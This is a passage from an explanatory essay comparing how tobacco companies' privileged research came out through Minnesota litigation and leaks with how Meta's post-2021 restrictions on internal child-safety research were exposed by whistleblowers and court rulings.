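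The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, vacated the ruling the same year without deciding whether there had been a fraud. It held that Sarokin had violated the statute on magistrate judges by considering evidence that the magistrate judge in the case had not seen. It also held that companies must have a chance to present evidence and argument before a judge applies the crime-fraud exception. The court removed Sarokin from the case because of his remark about concealment.

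The plaintiff's lawyers then ran out of money. In 1993, after ten years of tobacco litigation, their firm asked to withdraw with the privilege claims still unresolved. It had incurred millions of dollars in fees, according to *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997), a report by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for Reynolds had paraphrased General Patton to describe the strategy, writing that the company won these cases by making its opponents spend all their money, not by spending all its own.

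### The Brown & Williamson leak

The 4,000 pages that reached Stanton Glantz in May 1994 came from Merrell Williams, a former paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson. That was about three times as many pages as the company had produced in all its earlier lawsuits.

McDermott calls this theft. He writes that Williams first tried to extort money from the company and then gave copies of the documents to lawyers who were suing it, defying a Kentucky court's injunction. Lawyers Williams later worked with gave him a job, lent him money for a house and helped him buy a boat. Members of Congress and journalists also received copies. Glantz put the papers in a university library and on the internet. One federal judge criticised the company more than Williams. An appeals court upheld the result on other grounds but distanced itself from some of the judge's views.

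The leak showed other plaintiffs what kinds of documents existed, but it did not give them the originals, the surrounding files or much from the other companies. Many observers still thought there was little left to find. When Minnesota sued in August 1994, the companies offered to produce only what they had already disclosed elsewhere, and Minnesota refused the offer.

### Minnesota asks for the files

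Minnesota and Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick heard the case in a state court in St. Paul. The companies again objected that they did not understand ordinary terms such as "addictive", but by the end of the case they had produced about 35 million pages of documents.

The plaintiffs needed the indexes that industry lawyers had been building since the 1980s to find anything in a collection that size. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its indexes. The companies claimed that the indexes were work product, and Fitzpatrick agreed in part. He ordered them to hand over neutral entries such as dates, authors and titles, and to remove anything that reflected a lawyer's opinion. He calculated that without the indexes, five lawyers working twelve-hour days would need nine years to read nine million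 pages at a minute each. The companies fought the order for sixteen months, up to the U.S. Supreme Court, and lost. McDermott objects that the plaintiffs got the results of hundreds of thousands of hours of defence work for free.

Philip Morris had done biological studies abroad, through a laboratory in Cologne, and argued that it did not have to produce certain documents held by its affiliates. A handwritten note from the files of its former research director, Thomas Osdene, included the instruction "Ship all documents to Cologne". Osdene invoked his right against self-incrimination when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked him about it. Fitzpatrick called the company's failure to search its affiliates' files "an egregious attempt to hide information" and ordered it to produce the documents. American Tobacco never fully obeyed a similar order. The judge imposed $500,000 in sanctions on it and its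 successor, Brown & Williamson, and told the jury it could assume that the missing research was unfavourable.

### More than 230,000 withheld documents

The companies claimed privilege over more documents as the case went on. The minority staff of the Committee on Government Reform and Oversight put the number at over 150,000 in June 1997, and Ciresi and colleagues give a final figure of more than 230,000. Reynolds alone claimed privilege over more than 19,000 documents about scientific research on smoking and health, roughly 40 per cent of its claims.

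The privilege logs made these claims hard to test. Reynolds described more than 6,800 documents only with phrases such as "scientific research" or "smoking and health issues". Longer entries elsewhere were not much more informative. In the *Joint Defense Privilege Log for Liggett Joint Defense/Common Interest Privileged Documents*, many entries end with a reference to "a joint defense of pending or anticipated litigation", whether the subject is a congressional hearing or money for a research project. In November 1996 Fitzpatrick declined to treat the vague logs as a waiver of privilege, but warned the companies to provide more detail.

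In early 1997 Liggett, by far the smallest of the manufacturers, settled with the state and gave up its own privilege claims. The other companies objected to the release of about 2,400 Liggett documents, saying they belonged to the industry's joint defence. Gehan, the special master, agreed that Liggett could not waive the privilege for the others, so the settlement did not release the shared documents. It did, however, force the court to start ruling on them.

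A smaller set of papers, involving only Liggett, had already reached the House committee's minority staff. They concerned an experimental cigarette treated with palladium. According to a memo by Liggett's lawyers, condensate from its smoke produced up to 100 per cent fewer cancerous tumours in mice than condensate from ordinary cigarettes. The lawyers warned that selling the palladium cigarette could lead to more cancer lawsuits, and Liggett never sold it. Much of this material was real legal advice about the risk of being sued, so a rule that only separated science from legal advice would have left part of it secret.

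### Sorting and sampling

The companies wanted a judge or special master to read every disputed document. They suggested that Gehan start with about twenty. Brown & Williamson's lawyer said "we'll see" after he himself asked what would happen to the rest.

Fitzpatrick calculated that reviewing the documents one by one would take 12,500 hours, or more than six years, even at five minutes each. In May 1997 he ordered the parties to sort them by subject so that Gehan could rule on whole categories. The companies refused to propose any categories, so he adopted the plaintiffs' list of twelve. One category had three parts, which is why McDermott counts fourteen.

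Gehan tried the method first on the Liggett documents. These were his rulings on seven of the categories:

| Category | Documents he read | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Contested in earlier cases | All 292 | Release |
| No lawyer named as author or recipient | 6 of 122 | Privileged |
| Scientific research | 8 of 187 | Release |
| Communications among the companies' lawyers | 42 | Privileged |
| Special projects | 27 | Release |
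| Public statements | 4 | Release |
| Children and young people | 3 | Release |

He upheld privilege in the other seven categories, which covered topics such as advertising rules, additives and government regulation. In December 1997 Fitzpatrick ordered the release of 834 Liggett documents and, as a penalty, struck the companies' privilege claims over them. He asked whether the companies had claimed privilege for so many documents "simply to create more of a 'haystack'" in which to hide the important ones.

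Sampling produced errors in both withholding and releasing documents. Gehan read six documents that named no lawyer, found them mostly legal, and left the other 116 secret. He chose nine documents from the science category but could not find one. The privilege log lists the missing document as a 1966 memo from the British industry's research council asking the companies' lawyers for legal advice about research. The log entry may have been misleading, but Gehan recommended releasing the memo with the rest of its category without having seen it.

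### Why health research was not work product

The companies said they had prepared the research with their constant lawsuits in mind. Fitzpatrick answered that a manufacturer has a duty to keep up with the hazards of its product whether or not anyone sues. A company that must do the research anyway cannot easily argue that it did so because of a lawsuit. Fitzpatrick cited a 1964 memo as evidence that the industry knew of this duty. In it, Wakeham of Philip Morris warned that failure to do medical research "could give rise to negligence charges".

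Because the companies had used favourable health research in their advertising and public relations, he also thought they should not be able to claim privilege for unfavourable research.

Reynolds made a narrower argument, claiming privilege over more than 2,500 reports by a scientist named Frank Colby on the ground that he had written them as a consultant to the legal department. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Colby under oath whether he had done the work for the whole company, he replied that it "was channeled through the lawyers". The plaintiffs used his answer to argue that Reynolds had sent ordinary research through its legal department to claim privilege later.

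The special master added a ground for disclosure in February 1998, when he reported on the other companies' documents. He found that even if some of the research was ordinary work product, the plaintiffs had shown a substantial need for it. The companies were still denying in court that smoking caused disease or that nicotine was addictive while withholding research that might prove otherwise.

### What supported the finding of crime or fraud

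Privileged documents could still lose their protection under the crime-fraud exception. Fitzpatrick compared what the companies had told the public with what they knew. In 1958, visiting British scientists reported that, with one exception, everyone they met in the American industry and research world believed smoking caused lung cancer. Alan Rodgman, a Reynolds scientist, wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming". Yet in 1969 the Council for Tobacco Research told the press that there was "no demonstrated causal relationship between smoking and any disease".

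The companies asked Gehan to conclude that they had long publicly acknowledged a statistical link. He checked the documents they cited and refused. Some were affidavits written for the lawsuit, and the public statements mentioned the link only while denying that smoking was the cause.

The plaintiffs connected the lawyers with this conduct by citing the special projects, Wells's 1979 plan for routing BAT's research, and other evidence that lawyers had directed or suppressed studies. Gehan required proof by a preponderance of the evidence, a higher standard than many courts use, but he defined fraud broadly. He did not require proof that any smoker had relied on a false statement, because Minnesota's consumer-protection law did not. He also counted a company's failure to do proper safety research, or to warn customers about bad results, as criminal or fraudulent conduct. A court that required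 every element of ordinary fraud might have kept many of the same documents secret.

The plaintiffs strengthened their evidence in the second round with documents about nicotine and more detail about the closure of Reynolds's biology laboratory in 1970. The company had dismissed 26 scientists after early results showed emphysema in mice that inhaled smoke. In September 1997 Gehan had only been suspicious of the companies' lack of in-house research. By February he found it probable that they had agreed among themselves to avoid or cut back research on smoking and health, and he noted that they had not rebutted the evidence.

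### The objection to ruling by category

McDermott mainly objects that the court took away privilege from documents that no judge had read. He says the special master sampled 834 of more than 200,000 documents in the second round, less than half of one per cent. The 834 may be a mix-up, since it is also the number of Liggett documents that the judge released. His other figures don't depend on it. Philip Morris had about three hours to defend 175 sampled documents, or roughly a minute each. Ten defendants shared the categories, so one company could lose a sound claim because of another company's documents.

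He also says that Fitzpatrick openly accepted that some properly privileged documents would come out, and released some that he had acknowledged were privileged. One document that came out was a long memo on Reynolds's research history by its defence lawyers at Jones Day, where McDermott was a partner. The memo looks like classic attorney work product, but it is also some of the best evidence of suppression, because the lawyers recorded Teague's belief that Reynolds's general counsel had advised the company to collect and destroy his 1953 survey.

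Fitzpatrick answered that due process requires notice and a chance to be heard, but not a separate ruling on every page. The special master told the companies in advance which documents he would read and let them argue without the plaintiffs present. In July 1997 they called one witness, who discussed two documents, and at the October hearings they called none. After learning which documents were in the sample, they withdrew many of their privilege claims to them, which suggested that they had claimed too much. The special master kept those documents in the sample so that the withdrawals would not distort it.

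McDermott prefers the approach in the federal government's later case, where the court limited each side to 500 privilege challenges a month. At that rate, challenging every document in the Minnesota case would have taken 38 years. Such a limit works only if the plaintiffs can tell from the logs which documents to challenge, and in Minnesota they often could not. Fitzpatrick's answer is therefore convincing on the method as a whole, but much weaker on the documents he knew were privileged, because he could easily have held those back individually.

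The companies had waited until just before trial to appeal. In January 1998 the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that their challenge to the categories was too late and that they could not show another procedure would have protected them better. The special master's second report followed on 10 February, after the trial had begun, and Fitzpatrick adopted it on 7 March. The Court of Appeals again refused to intervene. On 27 March the state's Supreme Court also declined, calling line-by-line review "an impossibility". Justice Thomas of the U.S. Supreme Court denied a stay on 2 April, and the full Court did the same on 6 April. The companies handed over the documents soon afterwards.

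None of these appeals produced a ruling that the category method was lawful, and the Minnesota Supreme Court said it was not deciding that question. Other judges can therefore cite Minnesota as an example, but not as strong authority.

### How many documents, how late and at what cost

Ciresi and colleagues say the companies released about 39,000 documents in April 1998, while McDermott says 37,000. The figures differ almost certainly because McDermott counted what the American companies gave to Congress, which left out about 2,000 documents held in England. The 834 Liggett documents bring the total to roughly 40,000, but more than four-fifths of the withheld documents stayed secret.

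The delay varied a good deal with how a document came out:

| Document | Written | Came out | Delay | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds report on lung cancer and smoking | 1955 | 1998 | 43 years | Privilege ruling |
| David Hardy's warning about damaging admissions | 1970 | 1994 | 24 years | Leak |
| Philip Morris memo on lawyers' fears about nicotine research | 1980 | 1998 | 18 years | Privilege ruling |
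| Wells's "deadwood" memo | 1985 | 1994 | 9 years | Leak |
| BAT record of a meeting about a "spring clean" of loose papers | 1986 | 1998 | 12 years | Privilege ruling |

The title page of Rodgman's 1955 report, "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", gave no sign that he had written it for lawyers, but Reynolds described it in the privilege log as work done at the legal department's request to help with legal advice. Ciresi and colleagues concede that such reports look fairly innocuous today. They could have told smokers something about the danger in 1955, but by 1998 they were mainly useful for proving what Reynolds had known.

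The Minnesota plaintiffs, the state and a large insurer, needed nearly four years, more than twenty trial-court orders on privilege and more than five appeals to get the documents. They could keep litigating that long. The firm behind *Haines* had a more favorable first judge but could not afford to continue the case.

### From the courtroom to the public

The companies settled with Minnesota on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. They agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the fraud had happened, and Fitzpatrick had said that his crime-fraud ruling did not decide it either.

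In *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Kessler ruled in 2006, after a nine-month trial without a jury, that the major companies had violated federal racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for decades. She wrote that their lawyers told scientists what research to do and what to avoid, carried out policies for destroying documents, and "took shelter behind baseless assertions of the attorney client privilege". Her findings were final, and the appeals court upheld her judgment on liability in 2009.

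Court rulings produced nearly all of the roughly 35 million pages, while the leak supplied 4,000. The famous privilege rulings account for 39,000 documents. If these were about as long as the withheld documents that the House staff counted, they came to some 130,000 pages, or less than half of one per cent of the total. The rest came mainly from ordinary discovery orders, which the companies had resisted but which did not require a judge to override privilege.

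Congress was the first to make the disputed documents public. Representative Thomas Bliley, who chaired the House Commerce Committee, subpoenaed them and threatened the companies with criminal contempt. He posted the Liggett papers online in December 1997 and most of the others in April 1998. Publication did not settle whether plaintiffs could use them at trial. By 2002, McDermott had listed nine courts that found no waiver of privilege and four that found a waiver. The four included the court in *Haines*, which found a waiver eight years after Sarokin's ruling.

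Legal settlements kept the wider collection open to the public. The Minnesota agreement preserved two public depositories, one in Minneapolis for the American companies and one in Guildford for BAT. A national settlement with 46 states in November 1998 required the companies to put their documents on public websites. The University of California, San Francisco, which already held the Brown & Williamson papers, later gathered the companies' documents into a permanent searchable archive, which now has well over ten million documents.

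## What did Meta change about internal research after the 2021 leaks?

It took decades of lawsuits to get research out of the tobacco companies. Meta's research got out much faster because one employee could read it. Frances Haugen was a product manager working on political misinformation at Facebook, as the company was then called. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, including studies of how Instagram affected teenage girls. Those studies had little to do with her job, but Facebook's researchers posted their work on an internal network that most employees could search. She gave the documents to journalists, securities regulators and Congress, and testified in the Senate that October.

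Most of the evidence about what Meta did next comes from six of its researchers, four of whom had left the company. They submitted a disclosure to Congress in May 2025. Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them, says the disclosure also went to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath on 9 September 2025. Sattizahn had studied harm to users of Meta's virtual-reality (VR) headsets, and Savage had studied the headsets' younger users. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026) is the official record of the hearing.

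The six researchers supplied internal documents and their own declarations. A week after the hearing, ten senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The footnotes to their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2025), show which claims rest on documents and which on declarations. The difference matters because Meta disputes much of what the researchers say about its lawyers, and even a sworn declaration is only one person's memory of events.

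### New rules for sensitive research

Six weeks after Haugen's leak, Meta changed its rules for research on politics, children, gender, race and harassment, according to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (Silberling, 2025). In an internal Q&A, Meta told its staff that it now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics. Savage quotes the Q&A in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, citing the Washington Post's report on the disclosure. Because the explanation came from Meta itself, it is good evidence that the company restricted sharing on purpose.

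Accounts of how the restrictions worked in practice come from sworn testimony. Sattizahn told the senators that Meta locked down internal groups where researchers had shared their work, and that he could no longer share safety data with colleagues on other teams. Savage recalled in her written answers that a Facebook researcher gave her a long document on the bullying of children and warned her not to pass it on or say where she got it. Neither said how many employees lost access.

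The restrictions seem to have depended on the subject of the research rather than the product. In a further declaration, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Hidden Harms* (2026), Sattizahn swore that there were "no hard walls" between employees' work on Facebook, Instagram and VR. He was arguing that VR researchers knew a lot about Meta's other products. But he also testified that the company put its most sensitive research where nobody else would see it, while other researchers kept improving the products without thinking about safety.

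Both witnesses said the change also affected whether anyone could show what the chief executive knew. Before 2021, teams presented safety work to Zuckerberg in meetings called "Zuck reviews". Sattizahn testified that these stopped after Haugen's disclosure, and that managers then spoke of sensitive work going "up the chain" without naming Zuckerberg. He said managers told researchers that they did not want a record of what Zuckerberg had reviewed. This is his sworn recollection of what the managers said, and he did not identify them.

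The senators cite two exhibits as evidence of a formal "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra advance review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking. Researchers in sensitive areas also had an assigned lawyer. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes a requirement to share plans, data and reports with this lawyer for approval at every stage. After the hearing, Sattizahn added in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that lawyers had edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures.

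The researchers' joint statement to Congress alleges that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies, according to UploadVR's *Meta Reportedly Buried Research On Child Safety In Horizon Worlds*. Meta denies this. It told the Post that lawyers offer advice and suggestions but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. The senators make a similar charge, citing three exhibits as well as declarations, but they use a single footnote for a whole list of accusations, so it is hard to tell which exhibit supports which accusation.

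The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Sattizahn testified that his manager agreed he might well be right but said they had to listen to the lawyers anyway. If research managers always follow legal advice, the lawyers have a veto in practice, even though the managers formally make the decision.

At the hearing, Senator Ashley Moody described guidance that gave researchers two ways to limit the risk of sensitive work. They could bring in lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications from "adverse parties", or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "noncompliant" and "illegal". Both witnesses confirmed her description under oath. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that the internal documents contained similar advice to "be mindful" of how studies were framed and to avoid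 writing that something "violates" a law. This advice is among the best supported of the reported changes.

Moody assumed that "adverse parties" meant parents and children. Lawyers use the phrase for any opponent in a legal dispute, including a regulator or a parent who sues. Meta told the Post that it was not controversial for lawyers to explain privilege to researchers or tell them that some work might require legal advice.

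The advice about wording is easier to defend than the advice about privilege. A psychologist who runs a survey usually isn't qualified to say that a product breaks the law, and a careless "illegal" on a slide can look like an admission in court. Banning legal conclusions hides nothing as long as the researcher can still record what happened to users. But bringing in a lawyer *in order to* make a message privileged, like Wells's plan to send research reports through Brown & Williamson's law department, produces a weak claim of privilege that an opponent may still struggle to test.

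Meta also limited what researchers could ask teenagers, according to declarations, which are the only evidence the senators cite for these limits. Researchers could not ask questions that might lead a teenager to talk about dieting or body image, and the company turned down proposals to study those subjects directly. Both were among the subjects of the Instagram studies that Haugen had leaked. Meta's lawyers gave "regulatory concerns" and the risk to the company's reputation as reasons, according to an exhibit and a declaration that the senators cite. Questions about eating disorders may also distress a vulnerable teenager, which can be a good reason for care, but it was not among the reasons cited.

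Sattizahn also testified that in nearly every study, lawyers required him to have outside contractors collect the data, so that anything "too sensitive" could be erased. Researchers had to delete their raw data within 90 days to protect participants' privacy. If a lawyer had a slide removed from a report, this routine deletion would later destroy the data behind it, leaving a plaintiff with only the researcher's memory to rely on.

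### The interview in Germany

In April 2023, a Meta research team visited a family in western Germany, where the company had resumed headset sales in 2022 after a dispute over user data halted them for about two years. LeadingAge Ohio's *Employees Say Meta Suppressed Research on Child Safety* (2025), a repost of part of the Washington Post's story, describes the visit as two of the researchers recounted it. According to them, the mother said she did not let her sons interact with strangers in VR. Her teenage son then interrupted to say that he often met strangers there, and that adults had sexually propositioned his little brother, who was under ten, many times.

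Sattizahn testified that Meta tried to stop the moderator's questions during the interview, but that the mother kept asking her son to go on. He said the company afterwards asked the team to delete its notes and recordings. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025), citing the Post's report, adds that Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and that the final report left out the specific allegations.

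The account of the order therefore rests on Sattizahn's sworn testimony. A second researcher supports his description of the conversation with the family. If he is right about the deletion, the best evidence of what the boy said no longer exists. The final report could confirm that the allegations were left out, but probably not who made that decision.

Meta neither confirmed nor disputed these events. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy laws, which require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable consent from a parent or guardian. These laws are the American Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Sattizahn and Savage say the laws apply only if a company collects data directly from a young child or holds information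 that identifies one. They also say the mother had consented.

The researchers have a stronger argument on COPPA than on the GDPR. COPPA regulates what online services collect from children and is hard to apply to a conversation in a family's home. The GDPR covers information about an identifiable person even when somebody else provides it. A recording of a boy talking about his brother could easily identify the brother, so Meta had a plausible reason to delete it. But privacy law does not explain why the report left out the finding, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information and the report could have said, without identifying the brother, that a child under ten had received sexual propositions.

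### Questions that Meta's lawyers did not want asked

Sattizahn's early research on VR users found that 44 per cent had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks. The reported harms ranged from rudeness (39 per cent) to physical sexual advances (14 per cent). Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men. He testified that the legal team then told him the survey would not run again unless he removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm.

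He later wrote that when he objected, a lawyer whom he named answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." That quotation is from his recollection. He gave the subcommittee research results, so that part of his account is documented. His account of the instruction to remove the questions is sworn testimony. He also testified that lawyers told him dozens of times that such data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would reveal that Meta knew about the harm.

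The most direct evidence is a set of 2023 messages between a Meta lawyer and a researcher, parts of which Senator Richard Blumenthal read aloud from the Post's story. The lawyer suggested wording a question so "that participants do not volunteer information about users under 13". She also checked whether the researcher had directly asked adults if their children used the headsets, and replied "Okay. That's great" when he said he had not.

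Meta told the Post that the researcher had misunderstood the lawyer. It said she was helping him keep to his study's approved purpose, which did not include collecting information about children under 13. That could be true of one study, but Meta also had a legal reason not to learn its users' ages. A service meant for a general audience takes on duties under COPPA once it has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. A survey in which many parents mentioned their eight-year-olds could help prove that knowledge.

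Blumenthal also read out legal advice that followed a survey in which parents had given unwelcome answers about a safety tool. A lawyer advised that the team could not destroy the responses it already had, but could reduce or end such responses in future. This partly favours Meta, because at least in this instance a lawyer told it to keep existing data, but the advice also meant that Meta would know less afterwards.

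Savage testified that she faced similar limits. Meta hired her in 2022 as its first researcher dedicated to studying whether its VR software was safe for children, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. She said she was told not to investigate what kinds of harm children experienced in VR, and felt she would risk her job if she persisted. She turned instead to public app reviews, where users complained about sexual behaviour towards children. Reviews can show that a problem exists, but not what share of children it affects, and Savage told the senators that Meta would not let her do the research to find out.

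Savage also proposed Project Horton, a study of better ways to establish users' ages. She testified that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, approved it and that it received more than $1 million but was then cancelled without explanation. She inferred that only Zuckerberg could have overruled Bosworth. Meta says the leaders of its VR research team dropped the project because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answers that Meta had released the parental tools before it approved Horton, and that children often give a false birth date. The dates of the approval and the release are easy to check and would show which came first.

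Meta lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. Savage's work was supposed to support that change, but she wrote that the legal team never allowed her to do research with anyone under 13.

### Meta's defence

Lever said the researchers had taken a few examples and "stitched [them] together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She said Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, had produced research on youth safety in VR, and had consulted children and parents when it created accounts for 10- to 12-year-olds. She also cited safety features such as blocking other users, parental supervision, and default settings that let teenagers communicate only with people they know. Meta said the changes after Haugen's leak were meant to make research accurate and get its findings into product decisions.

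Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022, a count not limited to research on young people. Savage points out that approving a study is not the same as running it, as Project Horton shows, and Sattizahn says that he and the other whistleblowers did many of the studies themselves. The six allege that lawyers narrowed the questions and removed findings, which could happen however many studies Meta approved. They had not alleged that Meta stopped studying harm altogether, a claim the figure would be good evidence against.

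The ten senators asked for every application under the Social Issues Protocol that concerned minors, the reasons for any refusal or required change, and the names of the people who made those decisions. That list would be a much better test of both accounts than a total.

The two sides also disagree about the purpose of the rules. Savage wrote that research managers and her assigned lawyer presented them as protection for researchers whose work might leak, and that the legal team also said the rules would "mitigate risk" to Meta. The rules could serve both purposes as well as Meta's stated aim of better research, since a second reader may catch a weak claim. But that aim would not explain why the second reader should be a lawyer rather than another researcher.

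Meta has long argued that outsiders misread leaked research. After Haugen's disclosures, Zuckerberg said people were using the documents to "construct a false narrative". His complaint was fair for the best-known finding, that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied in 2021 that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. Blumenthal repeated it at the 2025 hearing without that qualification.

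A senior Meta data analyst made the same argument to a Tennessee jury in August 2026. He said the company should not release its user research because a famous leak had shown him that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The state was suing Meta for allegedly concealing harm to teenagers' mental health. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that the state's attorney general told the jury Meta's employees had learned a great deal from their research, but the public "warning never came".

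The risk that readers will misinterpret a study is a fair reason to publish it with its methods and limits instead of releasing a slide without them. It is a much weaker reason to publish nothing, since a company can warn users about a danger without releasing every study behind the warning. It also does not justify withholding findings from Meta's own safety teams, who are well placed to interpret them correctly.

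### Tracing the whistleblowers

In July 2026 two more of the six gave up their anonymity. Joshua DeFriez had worked on VR research and William Sevedge on wearable devices such as glasses. Their lawyers told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Meta had dismissed both men for cooperating with Congress. On 22 July the committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, wrote to Zuckerberg, Bosworth and two other executives, asking for a response by 5 August. Grassley (2026) attached the lawyers' letter but treated its claims as allegations, and invited Meta to correct him if it disagreed.

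According to the lawyers, DeFriez shared the Post's story on Meta's internal platform in September 2025, and the human resources department quickly deleted his post. His manager then told him the department had been monitoring him for seven months because of his complaints about internal censorship. Meta told him in January 2026 that a reorganisation had eliminated his job, and it dismissed Sevedge in May. The lawyers say each man had excellent reviews and was the only person on his team to lose his job at the time.

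That is circumstantial evidence of retaliation, but it could have other explanations. If the manager was right about the seven months, the monitoring began around February 2025, before the researchers disclosed to Congress, so it cannot have started in response to the disclosure. The dismissals still might have been a response. Sattizahn had also lost his job in 2024, about six months after he raised concerns that Meta was breaking COPPA.

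The lawyers also describe how Meta could have identified the two men. They say the company logs which employees open which files, and that it marked documents, including at least one that their clients gave to the committee, with codes unique to each employee. They also say Meta could switch on employees' computer cameras remotely, but cite no evidence for this. Meta also tried to learn the men's identities through litigation. In November 2025 it asked Sattizahn about them, and a court upheld his refusal to answer. According to the lawyers, Meta's side tried again when cross-examining him at a trial in New Mexico in February 2026.

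Many companies log access to confidential files for ordinary security reasons, but in the system the lawyers describe, the logs would also discourage leaks like Haugen's. She could browse widely in 2021, while researchers who open a sensitive report under this system have to assume that the company can trace it back to them.

Grassley quoted remarks about leaks that Bosworth made to employees in February 2025, which the technology site The Verge had reported from a recording. Bosworth said people often think a leak will pressure the company to change things, but "The opposite is more likely." Because the remarks were recorded, they are much firmer evidence than the account of the cameras. They show that a senior executive wanted to discourage leaks, but not why Meta dismissed anyone.

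### Documents unredacted in October 2026

Newly unredacted documents from a lawsuit against Meta became public in late October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta had set an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worsening mental health. The documents also show that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. This written evidence supports the researchers' general complaint without relying on their memories.

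Staff also discussed a "whisper strategy" against Haidt, according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026). Meeting notes do not necessarily show that people at Meta did what they hoped to do. One executive wanted a critical article from "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, according to Heer's *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (2026). Gelman says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticised Haidt's book, says Meta never approached her to shape what she says in public.

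Heer also quotes Cailin O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, who says Meta included lawyers on risky correspondence so that it could claim privilege, and that the judge rejected the claim. That would match the advice Moody described at the hearing, but O'Connor was commenting as an outsider, and including a lawyer does not prove the reason for doing so. Judges had already reached different conclusions about four other Meta documents, which concerned what the company's lawyers told researchers to do with their findings.

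## Why did courts disagree about the same four Meta documents?

The four documents are conversations among Meta researchers, written between 12 November 2022 and 7 July 2023, in which they repeated what company lawyers had told them to do with research on teenagers. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., read them and ruled that Meta could not keep them privileged. Less than three months later a federal judge in California read them and allowed Meta to keep them privileged. A state judge in Los Angeles reached the same result three days after that.

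The District of Columbia had sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that the company broke the District's consumer-protection law. The District's lawyers found the four documents among the material Meta produced, saw that they seemed to contain legal advice, and told Meta, which clawed them back. The District then asked the court to rule that the documents were not privileged, and its lawyers had to describe them partly from memory.

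Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the four documents privately. By her account, the first two relay advice to remove parts of Meta's research that showed the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts against it. In the third, researchers discuss the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth recounts legal advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. She noted that the lawyers' advice included the words "remove," "block" and "limit."

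In all four documents, researchers report the lawyers' advice second-hand. A researcher summarising a lawyer in a chat message may make the advice sound cruder than it was, but Meta did not dispute the messages' accuracy before Judge Williams.

These are the main rulings on Meta's privilege claims over its research, including several about other documents:

| Date | Judge or court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
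| 23 October 2025 | Williams, D.C. Superior Court | Meta must produce the four documents |
| 5 January 2026 | Williams | Refuses to reconsider |
| 12 January 2026 | Kang, federal court in California | The four stay privileged if Meta produces earlier drafts |
| 15 January 2026 | Kuhl, state court in Los Angeles | The four stay privileged |
| 18 May 2026 | Kang | Lawyers' messages about a slide deck stay privileged; Meta must produce the original deck |
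| 16 July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | Declines to overturn Williams's orders |
| 21 August 2026 | Gonzalez Rogers, federal court in California | No blanket privilege for lawyers' comments on research |
| September 2026 | Federal court in California | Meta must re-review 300 privilege claims |

### The D.C. ruling of October 2025

The District made three arguments, and Williams accepted only the last. The District first argued that Meta's privilege log described the documents too poorly for Meta to keep any claim of privilege over them. Williams thought the log insufficient, and she was "perplexed" by Meta's argument that a logging agreement in separate federal litigation relieved it of its duties in her court. But a log exists so that an opponent can assess documents it has not seen, and here the judge had read them and both sides described them as containing lawyers' advice. She therefore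 assumed, without deciding, that they were privileged.

The District also argued that Meta had waived privilege. In an October 2021 interview, Meta's head of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and buries it when it dislikes the implications. The District also said that researchers who appear in the documents had contradicted their messages in sworn testimony. Williams rejected both arguments because the executive had not revealed any legal advice or spoken to gain an advantage in a lawsuit, and the researchers had answered general questions while declining to say what the lawyers told them. A company can therefore publicly deny that it buries research and still keep its lawyers' advice on the subject secret. That result is uncomfortable, but under the opposite rule a company could hardly answer an accusation without having to disclose its lawyers' advice.

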